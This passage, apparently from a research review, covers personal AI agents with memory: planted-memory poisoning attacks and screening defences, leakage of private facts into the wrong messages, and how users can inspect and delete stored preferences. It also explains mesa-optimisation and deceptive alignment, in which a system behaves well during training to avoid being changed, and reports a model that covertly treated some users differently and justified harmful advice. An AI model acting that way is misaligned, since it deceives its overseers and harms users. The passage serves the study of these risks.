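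False feedback affects every user if it changes the agent's shared weights, but only one user if the agent saves it in that user's file. Attackers can still corrupt a personal file, because the agent may save text that somebody else wrote. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) made 360 attempts to influence an agent by planting content in its memory. The agent resisted 40% of them without protection and 85% when a language model screened new notes before they were saved. Even with screening, it resisted only 68% of the most effective type of attack.

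Mathematical guarantees are less developed. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) derives limits on how much harm an attacker can do by adapting to the learner during training, but tests them on a simple linear reward model. Neither screening nor such limits help with sincere mistakes, such as a thumbs-up for a booking that was never made.

### The right fact in the wrong place

A personal agent also has to judge when to use what it knows. A user's blood pressure belongs in a message to a doctor but not in one to a financial adviser. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten invented people, each with about 147 stored facts. It measured the share of sensitive facts that a model revealed at least once in a message where they did not belong. For GPT-5, this share rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and reached 25.1% when the model wrote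 five versions of every message.

Small risks add up over many tasks. If a model has a 1 in 400 chance of revealing a particular fact in each task, the chance of it doing so at least once in 40 tasks is about 10%. A test with one message per user would rarely detect the problem.

Telling the models to respect privacy did not solve the problem, as they tended to share either everything or nothing. GPT-4o revealed the smallest share of sensitive facts, 14.8%, but it also included only 43.9% of the facts that its messages needed. Goel and colleagues got a better result by having a separate model check each memory before it reached the agent. The share of tasks with a leak fell from 57.6% to 31.8%, while the share of helpful answers fell only from 74.9% to 70.1%.

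Better personalisation may make the problem worse. *BenchPreS* finds that models that follow stored preferences more closely also apply them more often where they don't belong. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how fine-tuning a model to be helpful can make it reveal private details unprompted.

### Notes, embeddings and activations

A user can correct a false note in an agent's memory only if they can find it. Xu and colleagues list plain text, embeddings and reward vectors among the forms in which agents store preferences, and the form affects what a user can inspect and remove.

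| Storage | Can the user read it? | Removing one preference |
|---|---|---|
| Written notes | Yes, if the product displays them | Delete the note and every copy |
| Embedding inferred from answers | No | Delete the relevant answers and infer the embedding again |
| A recurrent network's memory | No | Clear it and replay the history without that part |
| Model weights | No | Restore earlier weights and retrain |

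Written notes have the clear advantage, but current products don't fully use it. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites studies in which ChatGPT users had an incomplete picture of what its memory held. Asking an agent what it has stored is unreliable. When Goel and colleagues did so, the answers scored between 66% and 84% for completeness and accuracy. The best of five memory systems carried out 47% of requests to forget something, and three carried out none. No system made more than 4% of requested edits. Some products have deletion functions that the test did not use, so a page where users can edit their notes directly should do better.

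Researchers can examine an embedding indirectly. VariBAD's decoder, for instance, turns one into predictions of reward, which would show what the agent expects a user to like. Mikulik and colleagues translated a recurrent network's memory into counts of heads and tails, but they knew in advance which quantities to look for, and nobody knows that for a person's preferences.

Being able to read an agent's notes doesn't mean a user can tell how they affect the agent. Guo and colleagues found that giving Qwen3-8B harmless memories moved its internal representation of harmful requests towards that of harmless ones. A user who read those memories would have found nothing wrong with them.

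### Could the agent learn a goal of its own?

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) warn that training, which searches for weights that score well, could find a network that itself searches for actions that score well on some internal objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser. Training selects the internal objective only for the behaviour it produces, so that objective may differ from the one the designer intended.

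Suppose every goal on the half circle had a lamp beside it during training. An agent that looks for lamps and one that looks for reward would behave identically until they met a goal without a lamp. Likewise, an agent that seeks approval and one that seeks to help will behave the same as long as users approve only of real help. In the worst case, a system that understands it is in training could behave well to avoid being changed, then pursue its own objective later. Hubinger and colleagues argue that such a system would need to have an objective that persists across updates, understand something about the training process, and expect the threat of modification to end.

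Meta-RL is a good place to look for learned optimisation because its outer loop is designed to produce a learning procedure. RL² agents explore, remember the results and give up reward for information, although nobody programmed them to. There is also evidence that an agent can learn something narrower than "maximise reward". When Grigsby and colleagues trained a standard meta-RL agent only on walking forwards and then rewarded other movements, it failed to follow the new rewards.

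None of this requires an internal search, however. An agent can do well on a bandit problem by counting wins and losses and applying a fixed rule, and the networks that Mikulik and colleagues studied behaved almost exactly like agents that do this. The walking agent may have learned a habit, and so may the RL² agent that failed when the good arms changed from odd to even numbers. The RL² agent lost reward and showed no sign of skilfully pursuing something else. Small networks trained on bandits also have no information about their own training, so they cannot meet the conditions for deception. Results from these networks offer little reassurance about language models, whose training data includes a great deal about how developers train them.

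An agent can do harm without having a goal of its own. Williams and colleagues trained a model that learned to treat a few users differently, and ordinary tests missed this. When the researchers let the model reason in writing before it answered, it usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user. A hidden objective could explain this behavior, but a learned association between certain users and certain responses would explain it equally well.

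A practical test is to separate the reward from whatever the agent might be pursuing instead, for example by moving the lamp away from the goal or having users praise a bad answer. This test can detect only the substitutes the tester has thought of.
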